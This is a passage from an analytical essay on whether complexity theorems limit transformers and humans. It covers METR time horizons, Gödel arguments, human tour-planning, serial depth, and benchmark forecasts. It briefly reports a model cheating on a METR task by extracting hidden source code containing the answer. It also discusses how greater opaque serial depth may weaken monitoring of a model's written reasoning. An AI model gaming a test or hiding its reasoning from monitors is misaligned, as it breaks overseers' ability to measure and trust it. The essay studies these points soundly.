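METR warns on its chart that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". METR needs tasks that a model usually fails to locate the model's 50 percent point, and few such tasks remain. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also matter more now. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier models less.

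In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

In late 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to company records described in the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. At a constant error rate, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so 46 percent would fall to 21 percent,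 lower than the 35 percent reported. The type of work made a bigger difference than the length. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

Naam calculates from such data that 80 percent success corresponds to tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, far below the four hours on METR's chart. He concludes that the chart is badly misleading about real work. Part of the gap arises because METR times experts who are new to each project, and a specialist can be much faster. Another part comes from the tasks. METR acknowledges, in a passage Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, that software scores all of them automatically and that very few are "punishing". OpenAI's figures also have a weakness, because staff may give the agents different tasks as they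 improve.

### Using a per-step rate

A per-step error rate predicts success well when the steps are alike, each starts from an error-free record, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail. The Hanoi run came close to meeting these conditions, and the number of undecided steps fell with each round of voting much as the theory predicted. For a software project, we would also need to know how the error rate changes during the work, how often a retry repeats the original mistake, and how often the agent notices and fixes an error. We can't get these numbers from LeCun's formula or from a score on short questions.

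Extrapolating to high reliability is especially risky. Marcus objects that a 50 percent standard doesn't address reliable performance and that nobody has data at 95 or 99 percent. Without that data, the estimate depends heavily on the curve we assume. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon and assuming a constant error rate gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. Extending a logistic curve of the kind METR fits through both of the model's published horizons gives about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. For a single task, it takes about 300 runs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99 percent of the time.

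## Applying the same limits to human reasoners

One way to test the claim that a theorem stops AI from doing a task is to apply the same argument to people. If the argument implies that people can't do the task, but they regularly do it, the theorem can't be what stops a machine from doing it.

LeCun's formula is easy to apply to people. To multiply two 50-digit numbers by the school method, a person has to get about 5,000 digit operations right. At one slip per thousand operations, the chance of making no mistakes is $0.999^{5000}$, or about 0.7 percent. Yet before electronic computers, astronomers and insurers could rely on much longer hand calculations because the people doing them checked their work. The formula alone therefore doesn't prove that machines can't do long calculations.

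The test works only when the theorem's assumptions apply to people too. NP-hardness and undecidability results apply to people if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. The TC0 limit doesn't apply to a person with a pencil and plenty of time, so the fact that people can follow the five cups doesn't contradict the theorem.

### Turing's reply

Turing (1950) discussed an early argument of this kind, the "mathematical objection", in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. For any machine that has to answer yes-or-no questions, we can describe a second machine, related to the first in a fairly simple way. If we ask the first machine whether the second will ever answer "yes" to anything, it must give the wrong answer or none at all. Critics took this as proof that machines have a disability the human mind doesn't share.

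Turing's short answer to this objection was that its supporters had only stated, "without any sort of proof", that the human mind has no such limit. He didn't dismiss the objection completely, because the person who asks the question knows that the machine's answer is wrong and does feel superior. But he thought this feeling shouldn't count for much, because people often answer questions wrongly themselves and the questioner has beaten only one machine. Another machine might answer the same question correctly, and no one can beat all machines at once.

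People also show little sign of having a general method for deciding whether a program halts. Even for Turing machines with only five states and two symbols, mathematicians needed computers to work out which ones stop on a blank tape, and they didn't finish until 2024.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

In 1961 the philosopher J.R. Lucas tried to prove that people are exempt from such limits. His argument starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which is about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. For any formal system $S$ with enough arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence $G$ that amounts to "$S$ cannot prove this sentence". If $S$ could prove $G$, $S$ would be inconsistent. So if $S$ is consistent, it can't prove $G$, which makes $G$ true.

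Lucas argued that a machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to some formal system. The machine can't produce its own Gödel sentence $G$, but we can see that $G$ is true, so Lucas concluded that the mind is not that machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains that adding $G$ to the axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence.

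The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* reports wide consensus that such arguments fail. The standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that Gödel's theorem establishes only that *if* $S$ is consistent, then $G$ is true, and a machine can prove that conditional statement as well as we can. To assert $G$ itself, we would have to know that $S$ is consistent, and people can't always tell. In 1932 Alonzo Church, one of the founders of computability theory, suggested to Gödel that the theorem would not apply to a new system of logic Church had devised. Two logicians later proved that Church's system was inconsistent.

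Lucas accepted that people contradict themselves but described their inconsistencies as "mistakes rather than set policies", because people usually drop a contradiction once they notice it. That seems true, but a machine could do the same. And dropping the contradictions they notice doesn't guarantee that someone's beliefs are consistent at any particular moment.

C.H. Whiteley applied the theorem's trick to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it. If he doesn't, the sentence is true, and everyone else can say so without contradiction. Nobody concludes from this that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

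Paul Benacerraf also objected that a person could be equivalent to a formal system so complicated that nobody can write down its Gödel sentence. The person could then be a machine without being able to find out which one. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him find the sentence, but this assumes their help would be enough.

The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a version that starts from one's own reasoning. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets it out as follows. Suppose a system $F$ captures all my reasoning. Since I know that I am sound, meaning that I prove only truths, $F$ must be sound too. So must $F'$, which is $F$ plus the assumption that I am $F$. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of $F'$ is true, although $F'$ can't prove it. This is supposed to show that no system captures my reasoning. But the argument assumes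 that I know I am sound, and Church's experience is a reason to doubt that anyone knows this.

Penrose also concluded that consciousness must arise from quantum processes, and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics. If brains did use physics that no computer could simulate, undecidability results might not apply to people, but Gödel's theorem gives no good reason to believe that they do. Gödel himself concluded only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no one can ever solve. He preferred the first option, but for philosophical reasons that go beyond the theorem.

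### A hundred steps

A brain has a limited number of parts and a limited speed. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, gives about $10^{11}$ neurons with about $10^4$ connections each. People can name a picture or decide whether a sound is an English noun in about half a second, and a neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. If we take 5 milliseconds per step, the longest chain of dependent steps is

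$$\frac{500 \text{ ms}}{5 \text{ ms}} = 100 .$$

*Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) turned this into the "hundred-step rule". The best AI programs of the time took millions of steps for less general versions of these tasks, so the brain had to work very differently. A few years earlier, Feldman and Ballard had proposed highly parallel networks as an alternative to models of thought based on serial computers.

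A course page from the University of Hong Kong raises two objections to using the estimate against conventional programs. One is that the number of steps depends on what we count as a step. A neuron with 10,000 inputs combines them all in one step, but a circuit that adds numbers two at a time needs 14 rounds to do the same, so 100 neural steps could correspond to 1,400 elementary ones. The other is that conventional programs don't have to be serial. Both objections are fair, and the estimate therefore limits only serial depth, not the total amount of work. If every neuron takes part in every step, up to $10^{17}$ signals can cross connections in half a second.

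A quick human judgement is therefore limited in much the same way as a transformer's single pass. If we treat a neuron as a gate that fires when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, half a second of brain activity is a threshold circuit with a depth of about 100. Adding neurons would make the circuit wider but not deeper. If TC0 differs from NC1, no method that uses 100 such steps and a polynomial number of neurons can track five cups through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps. People can still follow the cups by watching the swaps one at a time and taking as long as they need.

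People can't track swaps among five cups very fast. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour has an information throughput of about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in at least a billion. There are ten ways to choose two cups out of five, so a random swap carries about 3.3 bits. If that rate also limits how fast someone can register swaps, a person can follow about three per second. A thousand swaps would take five and a half minutes, and a million would take almost four days without a break. Zheng and Meister say it is still unexplained why behaviour is so much slower than the senses, and, relatedly, why people can think about only one thing at a time.

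### Multiplying in the head and on paper

People also have limited working memory. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in mind. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is about four when people can't rehearse the items or combine them into larger groups.

Consider $4{,}837 \times 7{,}258$ again. The school method produces four rows:

$$38{,}696 + 241{,}850 + 967{,}400 + 33{,}859{,}000 = 35{,}106{,}946 .$$

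After working out the third row, someone doing this mentally must remember the eight digits of the question, the running total of 280,546 and the new row of 967,400. That is 20 digits, far more than four or seven items unless the person can group them. With pencil and paper, each step involves only a couple of digits and a carry.

Paper also makes it easy to check the result. One old method is to add up the digits of each number until a single digit remains. Both 4,837 and 7,258 reduce to 4, and $4 \times 4 = 16$ reduces to 7, so their product should also reduce to 7, and 35,106,946 does. This check detects any single miscopied digit in the answer unless a 0 has become a 9 or the reverse.

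If someone multiplies two numbers wrong in their head but right on paper, we don't say that they can't multiply. The same applies to a language model that fails when it has to answer at once but succeeds when it can write out the steps. Testing either one without written steps still shows how much they can do unaided, which matters if they will have to work that way in practice.

### Why the size of the machine matters

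According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boyer objected to Lucas's argument on the grounds that a person produces only a finite amount of output in a lifetime, so a machine could store and reproduce all of it. Lucas answered that the question is what a living person *could* do, including things they have not done yet.

A table that covers everything a person could do would have to be larger, with a suitable reply to every possible conversation. Aaronson discusses such a table in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. If conversations have a maximum length, the table is finite, so some program can reply suitably throughout any such conversation. Anyone who claims that no program can do this must therefore mean that no program of reasonable size and speed can.

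At 10 bits per second, a person can produce about 3,000 bits in five minutes, so the table needs entries for $2^{3000}$, or roughly $10^{903}$, different inputs. The observable universe has only around $10^{80}$ atoms. Each extra second of conversation multiplies the number of entries by about a thousand, whereas a person uses the same brain for a conversation of any length. This is why the difference between polynomial and exponential growth in resources matters for claims about minds. The existence of the table proves almost nothing about thinking, but a compact program that converses equally well must exploit some structure in language and the world.

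In the passage on robots and heuristics that Gwern quotes, Aaronson writes that if P differs from NP, the resulting limit might plausibly apply to brains as well as computers. He doesn't use complexity to rank people above machines.

### How people plan short tours

People do surprisingly well on at least one NP-hard problem, the travelling salesperson problem. In 1996 James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod asked volunteers to draw short round trips through 10 or 20 points on a page. The volunteers' tours were close to the best known ones and, by the researchers' measure, ten times better than those from three well-known computer heuristics. On average, they also beat more than 99.9 percent of random tours, but that is a low standard because, with 20 points, about 60 trillion tours are in the best 0.1 percent.

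*Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems with Varying Numbers of Nodes* (Dry, Lee and colleagues, 2006) extended the tests to as many as 120 points. The time people took grew roughly in proportion to the number of points, while the number of steps in the Held–Karp method more than doubles with each added point.

These results don't show that people can solve an NP-hard problem quickly. The volunteers looked for a good tour and didn't have to prove that it was the shortest. They also saw the points laid out on a page, which helps more than a table of distances would. Ormerod and Chronicle (1999), in *Global perceptual processing in problem solving*, found that the closer a tour was to the optimum, the more people judged it to be a good figure. A person who draws a pleasing shape may therefore get a short route without comparing many alternatives.

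Researchers disagree about how people draw these tours. MacGregor and Ormerod proposed that people start from the outer boundary of the points and work inwards. Other researchers proposed that the visual system first groups the points into clusters and then fills in the detail. Always going to the nearest unvisited point is a poor explanation because, as MacGregor notes, it gives worse tours than people draw and often makes lines cross, which people rarely do.

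Crossings matter because uncrossing two lines always shortens a tour on a flat page. The shortest tour therefore has no crossings, and any tour without crossings visits the points on the outer boundary in their order around the edge. If every point is on the boundary, the shortest tour is the outline. MacGregor and Ormerod predicted that difficulty would depend on the number of points inside the boundary instead of the total, and both of their experiments supported this. But people who merely avoid crossings would also visit the boundary points in order, so the order alone doesn't show that they start from the boundary.

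### The tractable cognition thesis

Iris van Rooij, the first author of the theorem on learning human-like AI, had earlier applied complexity theory to people. Her 2008 tractable cognition thesis is that human mental abilities are limited to functions that a system with limited resources can compute in a realistic time. If a psychologist proposes that people solve some problem, and it turns out to be NP-hard, the theory can't be right for all inputs. The psychologist then has to find out which restricted version people solve.

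Many researchers had taken "realistic time" to mean polynomial time. Van Rooij argued that this rules out too much, because an exponential cost may be harmless if it depends only on some feature of the input that stays small in everyday life. She proposed using fixed-parameter tractability, which requires a running time of the form

$$f(k)\, n^c ,$$

where $n$ is the size of the input, $k$ is the feature that stays small and $c$ is a constant. The function $f$ may grow exponentially.

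Tours again provide an example. In 2006 Vladimir Deineko and colleagues published an exact method for points on a flat surface that takes on the order of $2^k k^2 n$ steps, where $k$ is the number of points inside the outer boundary. For 100 points, with the constant factor set to one, this gives:

| Points inside the boundary | Steps | Time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80,000 | 0.00008 seconds |
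| 10 | 10 million | 0.01 seconds |
| 20 | 42 billion | 42 seconds |
| 50 | $2.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 8,900 years |

All four rows have the same number of points, so the total alone is a poor guide to difficulty. MacGregor and Ormerod's experiments suggest that the number of inner points also affects how hard the problem is for people, but they don't suggest that people use this algorithm.

Van Rooij and her colleagues have argued that it is often not enough to say that people only approximate the ideal answer, because for some problems, including important kinds of reasoning about probabilities, even an approximate answer is NP-hard to find. A theorist who appeals to approximation still has to explain what makes everyday cases easier.

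Under the thesis, people are subject to these limits but can still do what they evidently do. When a hardness proof conflicts with human ability, van Rooij corrects the description of the task. We should do the same for machines. If planning is NP-hard in general and a model produces good plans, the model is solving an easier version, just as people do. If it produces bad plans, we need to check whether the versions it failed on were hard before blaming complexity.

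### Differences between people and models

The comparison is limited because the brain has many loops that a single pass through a standard language model lacks. These loops carry signals from later areas back to earlier ones, so the brain can keep working on a problem after the first half-second without writing anything down. A model that answers in one pass is therefore comparable to a person who answers at a glance, and human success after a minute of silent thought doesn't show that one pass could do the same. The theorems about a single pass describe a real difference between people and models, although written reasoning removes much of it.

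People also learn as they work. Someone who moves discs in the Tower of Hanoi may notice a pattern and keep using it, and the practice changes their brain. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a task, though it can use what it wrote earlier. Learning doesn't free people from NP-hardness or undecidability, since programs that change themselves face the same limits. But it may help people find a method that the model didn't learn in training. This is a difference in learnability, which results on expressivity don't address.

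Another difference is that a person who loses track of the red ball often knows it and can ask to see the swaps again. But people don't always notice their errors, as Church's inconsistent logic shows, and earlier mistakes don't always lead a model to make more, as Sinha and colleagues found with the "thinking" versions of Qwen3. None of these theorems determines how often a system notices its errors, so that has to be measured.

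A limit that applies to both people and machines can take effect at very different problem sizes. Feldman and colleagues wrote in 1987 that electronic switches were already a million times faster than neurons. A millionfold speedup adds only about 18 cities to the largest tour that the Held–Karp method can solve exactly in a given time. If a task's running time grows in proportion to its size, the same speedup allows a task a million times larger, which is why a short program can follow in about a second the million swaps that would take a person days.

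A limit that people share with AI is no evidence that AI will stop near the human level. Gwern imagines an ant with "galaxies of notebooks" and billions of years, which could perhaps work out everything that people do. The ant and the person have the same powers in that idealised sense, but a real ant doesn't live long enough to fill one notebook.

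## Making forecasts that the theorems support

To predict the result of a single test from a theorem about inputs of every length, we have to add facts that the proof leaves out, such as how many layers a particular model has and what its training covered. The prediction can then be wrong even though the theorem is true.

A forecast is testable only if it specifies the task, the system, the input length, the number of steps the system may take before it answers, the success rate and the cost. If any of these is missing, people can explain away a result that contradicts the forecast. For example, if the forecast is only that language models can't track state, a critic can dismiss a success because the model wrote out its working, and a defender can dismiss a failure by saying the model needed more tokens.

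### Ten thousand swaps

Here is a full forecast for the five cups:

| What to name | In this example |
|---|---|
| Task | Give the order of all five cups after a series of random swaps of positions |
| System | A standard transformer with 32 layers, room for 150,000 tokens and no tools |
| Input length | 10,000 swaps, or 70,000 tokens at seven tokens a swap |
| Steps allowed | None in the first test; the full arrangement after every swap in the second |
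| Success rate | The share of 200 new puzzles with all five positions right |
| Cost per puzzle | 7 written tokens in the first test; 70,000 in the second, or about 12 minutes at 100 tokens a second |

For the first test, we can base a forecast on Merrill and Sabharwal's work on depth, but not on the TC0 ceiling, which doesn't give the length at which a 32-layer network fails. Their hand-designed network needs 61 layers for 10,000 swaps, and the line they fitted to trained networks gives 48. By the same line, 32 layers are enough for only about 1,000 swaps, even in networks trained solely on this task. We should therefore expect a general-purpose model with 32 layers to do no better than guessing on 10,000 swaps. An even number of swaps can produce only 60 of the 120 arrangements, so a well-informed guess is right 1.7 percent of the time, or about three times in 200. Twenty correct answers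 out of 200 would be strong evidence against the forecast.

This forecast is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. The deepest networks in the experiment had 24 layers, for which the line gives about 310 steps, so we are extending the line to lengths more than thirty times greater. The model should also solve puzzles with five swaps first, to show that it understands the format.

The forecast doesn't apply to a model with 80 layers. Even if we treat each of the 70,000 tokens as a separate symbol, the hand-designed network needs only 73 layers. An 80-layer model may well fail when it has to answer at once, but the likely reason would be its training.

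In the second test, each line requires only a lookup and an exchange, so the number of layers should no longer be an obstacle. The result depends on the error rate per line, $e$. If errors are independent and the model never repairs one, the chance of a correct final arrangement is about

$$(1-e)^{10{,}000} .$$

Sinha and colleagues' results for GPT-5 on running sums imply about one error in 10,000 steps. At that rate, the model would solve 37 percent of the puzzles. To solve 90 percent, it would have to make no more than one error in about 95,000 steps.

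We can measure $e$ on shorter puzzles first. A thousand puzzles of 200 swaps contain 200,000 lines. If we find 20 errors, the true rate is probably between 0.6 and 1.5 per 10,000 lines, so we would forecast a success rate between 21 and 54 percent on the long puzzles. A success rate far below that range would suggest that errors become more common as the text gets longer, and one far above it would suggest that the model corrects some of its errors.

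With a Python interpreter and the swaps in a file, the model would need to write only about 70 tokens. Once its program passed a test on a few swaps, we would expect it to succeed almost every time.

If the 32-layer model did well in the first test, the TC0 theorem would still hold. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that when a transformer generalizes perfectly to harder cases than those it was trained on, this hints that the problem is in TC0. Such a result would therefore be weak evidence against the conjecture that the problem is outside TC0.

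### Depth, width and model size

The example depends on a more general prediction that long chains of dependent steps require written steps, more layers or a tool, and that extra width can't replace these. The best evidence for the claim about width comes from Merrill and Sabharwal's six-layer networks. If we extend their line for width to 10,000 steps, each vector would need about $2^{1395}$ entries, a 420-digit number. The exact figure is unreliable so far outside the data, but no plausible correction would make such a width practical.

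*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar comparison for a simulated humanoid learning to move. A network with eight layers of width 256 did better than one with four layers of width 4,096, although the wider network has over a hundred times as many weights between its layers. The comparison covers only one task, and the deeper network may simply have been easier to train on it.

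Larger language models gain relatively little depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* calculates that one pass has a serial depth of at most 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. The number of weights grows 27-fold between the two models, but the bound on depth only 2.6-fold. Sheffield and colleagues, who count elementary operations slightly differently, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

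$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of the vectors and $S$ the number of tokens. With 80 layers, $d = 8{,}192$ and 131,072 tokens, this is 6,880. Doubling the width adds 320, whereas doubling the number of layers adds 6,880.

The effect of slow growth in depth depends on the problem. For the five cups, about five extra layers double the length a trained network can handle. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for some other problems, such as Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. In every round, eight fixed rules determine each cell's new state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell after many rounds is P-complete, which means that simple circuits can translate every other problem in P into it. If a method could make this prediction with depth that grew only with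 a power of the logarithm of the input length, every problem in P would have such a method, which few complexity theorists expect. We should therefore expect extra layers to help much less with Rule 110 than with the cups. Liu and Preechakul's paper notes that this result also concerns the worst case, and that parallel methods may handle most of the cases people meet in practice.

### What parallel designs have in common

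The parallelism tradeoff, as Merrill and Sabharwal first stated it, predicts that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. State-space models such as Mamba fit this prediction, but newer designs show that it was too strong.

A traditional recurrent network includes a nonlinear step in each memory update, so it has to process tokens one after another. Linear recurrent networks leave this step out. Each token then multiplies the memory by a matrix and adds a term, and the hardware can combine these operations in pairs, as the helpers did with the swaps. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that what such a network can compute depends on which matrices it can use. Mamba's matrices only rescale each entry of the memory, which keeps it within TC0. Two newer designs, DeltaNet and RWKV-7, also let entries mix and can track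 the five cups in a single pass.

We can check this for DeltaNet, whose matrices have the form $I - \beta k k^\top$. The matrix swaps entries 1 and 3 and leaves the others unchanged when $\beta = 2$ and $k$ has $1/\sqrt{2}$ in the first entry, $-1/\sqrt{2}$ in the third and zero elsewhere. The range of $\beta$ therefore matters. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues cite a result that a fixed-precision DeltaNet can't even compute parity if $\beta$ must stay below 1.

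This extra power reduces speed only slightly. Real chips can't add a million numbers in one step, so even a transformer needs a number of parallel rounds that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Merrill and colleagues give the figures in the first and last rows below for inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, leaving out constant factors. The middle row is based on their estimate that the richer linear networks need about three times as many rounds as a transformer.

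| Design | What one pass can express | Parallel rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers and Mamba | Only problems in TC0 | 16 to 20 |
| DeltaNet and RWKV-7 | Also the five cups and long products of matrices | 48 to 60 |
| Nonlinear recurrent networks | Also some problems about finding paths through a network of links | 256 to 400 |

The paper's experiments, which used artificial tasks, agree with the theory. Only nonlinear recurrent networks did well on a path-finding task. These networks and the richer linear ones learned to multiply long series of matrices, but transformers and Mamba did not. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adds that models combining transformer and linear recurrent layers can express tasks that neither type can alone, and can be parallelized about as well as transformers.

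The original prediction holds only in a narrower form. A design that always finishes in a few dozen rounds can't solve problems that need thousands, which is true almost by definition. The more interesting claim, that a design as parallel as the transformer could do little more than the transformer does, now looks wrong.

### Reasoning that stays inside the network

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that an idealised looped transformer can solve exactly the problems that majority-gate circuits of logarithmic depth can solve, if it has enough blank tokens and the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input length. These problems include the five cups and finding a path through a network, both believed to lie outside TC0. Other designs go further and pass a vector back into the network in place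 of a written token, which researchers call latent reasoning.

Opaque serial depth measures how much of this work a design allows between one readable token and the next. Sheffield and colleagues explain how it grows:

- In a standard model, writing more tokens doesn't increase it, because each token is readable.
- In a looped model, it is the depth of the block multiplied by the number of loops.
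- In latent reasoning, it is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of unwritten steps.

If the 80-layer model above took 1,000 latent steps, its depth would rise from 6,880 to almost 7 million. Sheffield and colleagues find no openly available model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000. They estimate that even doubling depth through loops would match years of growth under the present approach. Developers can calculate depth before they train a model, which makes it useful for forecasts.

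The result also depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, an experimental Google model, revises a block of text over several passes instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* gives an upper bound on its opaque serial depth of 608,016 if the states between passes are unreadable and 23,571 if they are readable. The corresponding ordinary Gemma model has a bound of 21,235. The larger figure assumes 48 passes, but in practice the model uses 12 to 16, so its usual depth is about a third as large.

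A large upper bound doesn't prove that a model carries out long chains of reasoning. Liu and Preechakul's team proved that a diffusion model built around a TC0 network stays within TC0 however many passes it makes. The theorem assumes the network is well trained and the answer doesn't become more complex as the problem grows. A model that writes long blocks of text, such as DiffusionGemma, may not meet the second condition, so the theorem doesn't settle how much serial work it can do.

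Depth matters to anyone who reads a model's reasoning to find out how it reached its answer. If the answer requires a longer chain of reasoning than one pass can hold, the model has to write down some intermediate results. With a deeper pass, it can leave out more of them. Low depth doesn't guarantee that the text is clear or complete, however, because a model can still do shorter pieces of reasoning without writing them down. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report depth alongside direct tests of how much the text reveals. OpenAI has reported that monitoring written reasoning works substantially less well for its Astra model than for earlier ones. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, but they say the cause is unclear.

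Depth is also a poor guide to how well a trained model does without written reasoning. Models did badly on both the running sums in Sinha and colleagues (2025) and the mathematics problems in Kurtulush (2026) when they had little or no room to write out their working, and no theorem predicts either failure. For a general-purpose model that has to answer at once, such measurements are a better basis for a forecast than its depth.

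### The cost of long chains

According to the serial scaling hypothesis of Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, progress on many important problems requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem inherently serial if no polynomial-size circuits can solve it with a depth bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input length. By that definition, the five-cups problem is not inherently serial, although a transformer that answers immediately has trouble with it.

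The hypothesis covers cellular automata such as Rule 110, the motion of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical questions. The case is weakest for mathematical questions. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues point out that a school word problem can be drawn as a network of arithmetic operations, and that evaluating such a network is P-complete. But that result is about networks of unlimited depth. A question that takes eight operations is a very shallow network, so the theorem doesn't show that the question needs a long chain of thought.

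They also cite evidence from trained models. On four sets of mathematics problems, one long chain of reasoning did better than a majority vote over several shorter chains with the same total number of tokens. On a set of difficult science questions, adding more votes stopped raising accuracy, while longer reasoning continued to raise it. These results support the hypothesis but don't isolate the effect of serial steps, because voting also fails when the model's most common answer is wrong.

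The time it takes to generate a given number of tokens depends on how many are generated in parallel. At 100 tokens a second, eight attempts of 1,000 tokens each take ten seconds if they run in parallel, whereas a single chain of 8,000 tokens takes 80. A chain of a million tokens takes almost three hours, and extra chips shorten the wait only if they speed up the generation of each token. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues therefore argue for faster sequential hardware as well as new model designs.

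This supports the forecast that if a system uses the same method on a longer problem, and each step depends on the one before, its running time will grow at least in proportion to the number of steps. The forecast can fail if the system finds a shorter method, as people have for many calculations that once seemed to need a long series of steps.

### Dates, capability levels and two benchmarks

None of the theorems contains a date, a price or a measure of overall ability. They don't predict when a developer will add layers, allow more written reasoning or connect a tool, and after any of these changes a theorem's assumptions may no longer hold for the system. Economic effects are even harder to infer from the proofs, because they also depend on which tasks employers need done and how many errors they can accept.

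FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, illustrates the danger of reading a low score as a structural limit. Yuan and colleagues reported a top score of 29.2 percent, by GPT-5.2 Pro, and wrote that such low scores reflect the "intrinsic difficulty" of discrete reasoning. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI (June 2026) released a corrected set of 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, between the two reports. The release was part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the increase may come from better questions, but the later score makes a structural barrier on these problems unlikely.

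ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar environments that people can solve. The best AI score at its release in March was 0.50 percent, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for Astra. The model reached 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Only the first score is suitable for comparison with other models. Because the same model's scores differed by 37 percentage points on the same day, a forecast has to describe the whole system, including the harness.

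These gains don't refute any of the theorems. Nobody had proved that either benchmark's tasks were impossible for a model that can write out its reasoning, so the early low scores weren't evidence for the theorems either.

### The case for new architectures

Yuan and colleagues take the opposite view, concluding that transformers' failures at exact reasoning come from "fundamental architectural properties, not merely from training or data deficiencies". They think written reasoning helps only partly, so they recommend models that combine neural networks with symbolic programs or add an explicit memory.

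Part of their argument rests on the mistaken claim that a transformer with $M$ layers can reliably pass information along only $M$ positions. Their example is the carries in a long addition. But attention can reach any earlier position in one layer, and carries don't have to move one place at a time. In binary addition, a position receives a carry exactly when some lower position has two 1s and every position in between has at least one 1. A circuit can check this for all positions at once. The balanced tree for the cups is another counterexample, since 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps.

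Liu, Preechakul and colleagues make a better case for new architectures. They accept that a transformer can escape the single-pass limit by writing out its steps, but argue that today's models and hardware still suit parallel work better than long sequences of steps. They recommend adding recurrent structures, while acknowledging that recurrence often makes a network harder to train. If they are right, we should expect slower progress on problems such as detailed physical simulation than on problems that split into independent parts. Their argument doesn't imply a fixed limit, and they note that an approximate answer may be good enough in practice.

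New architectures may also arrive without any slowdown. The open model Kimi-K3 already uses layers from the DeltaNet family, according to Sheffield and colleagues. A fair test would compare such a model with an ordinary transformer of the same size and training. If the limits on a single pass matter in practice, the DeltaNet model should track more swaps when both models must answer immediately, and its advantage should shrink when both can write out every step.
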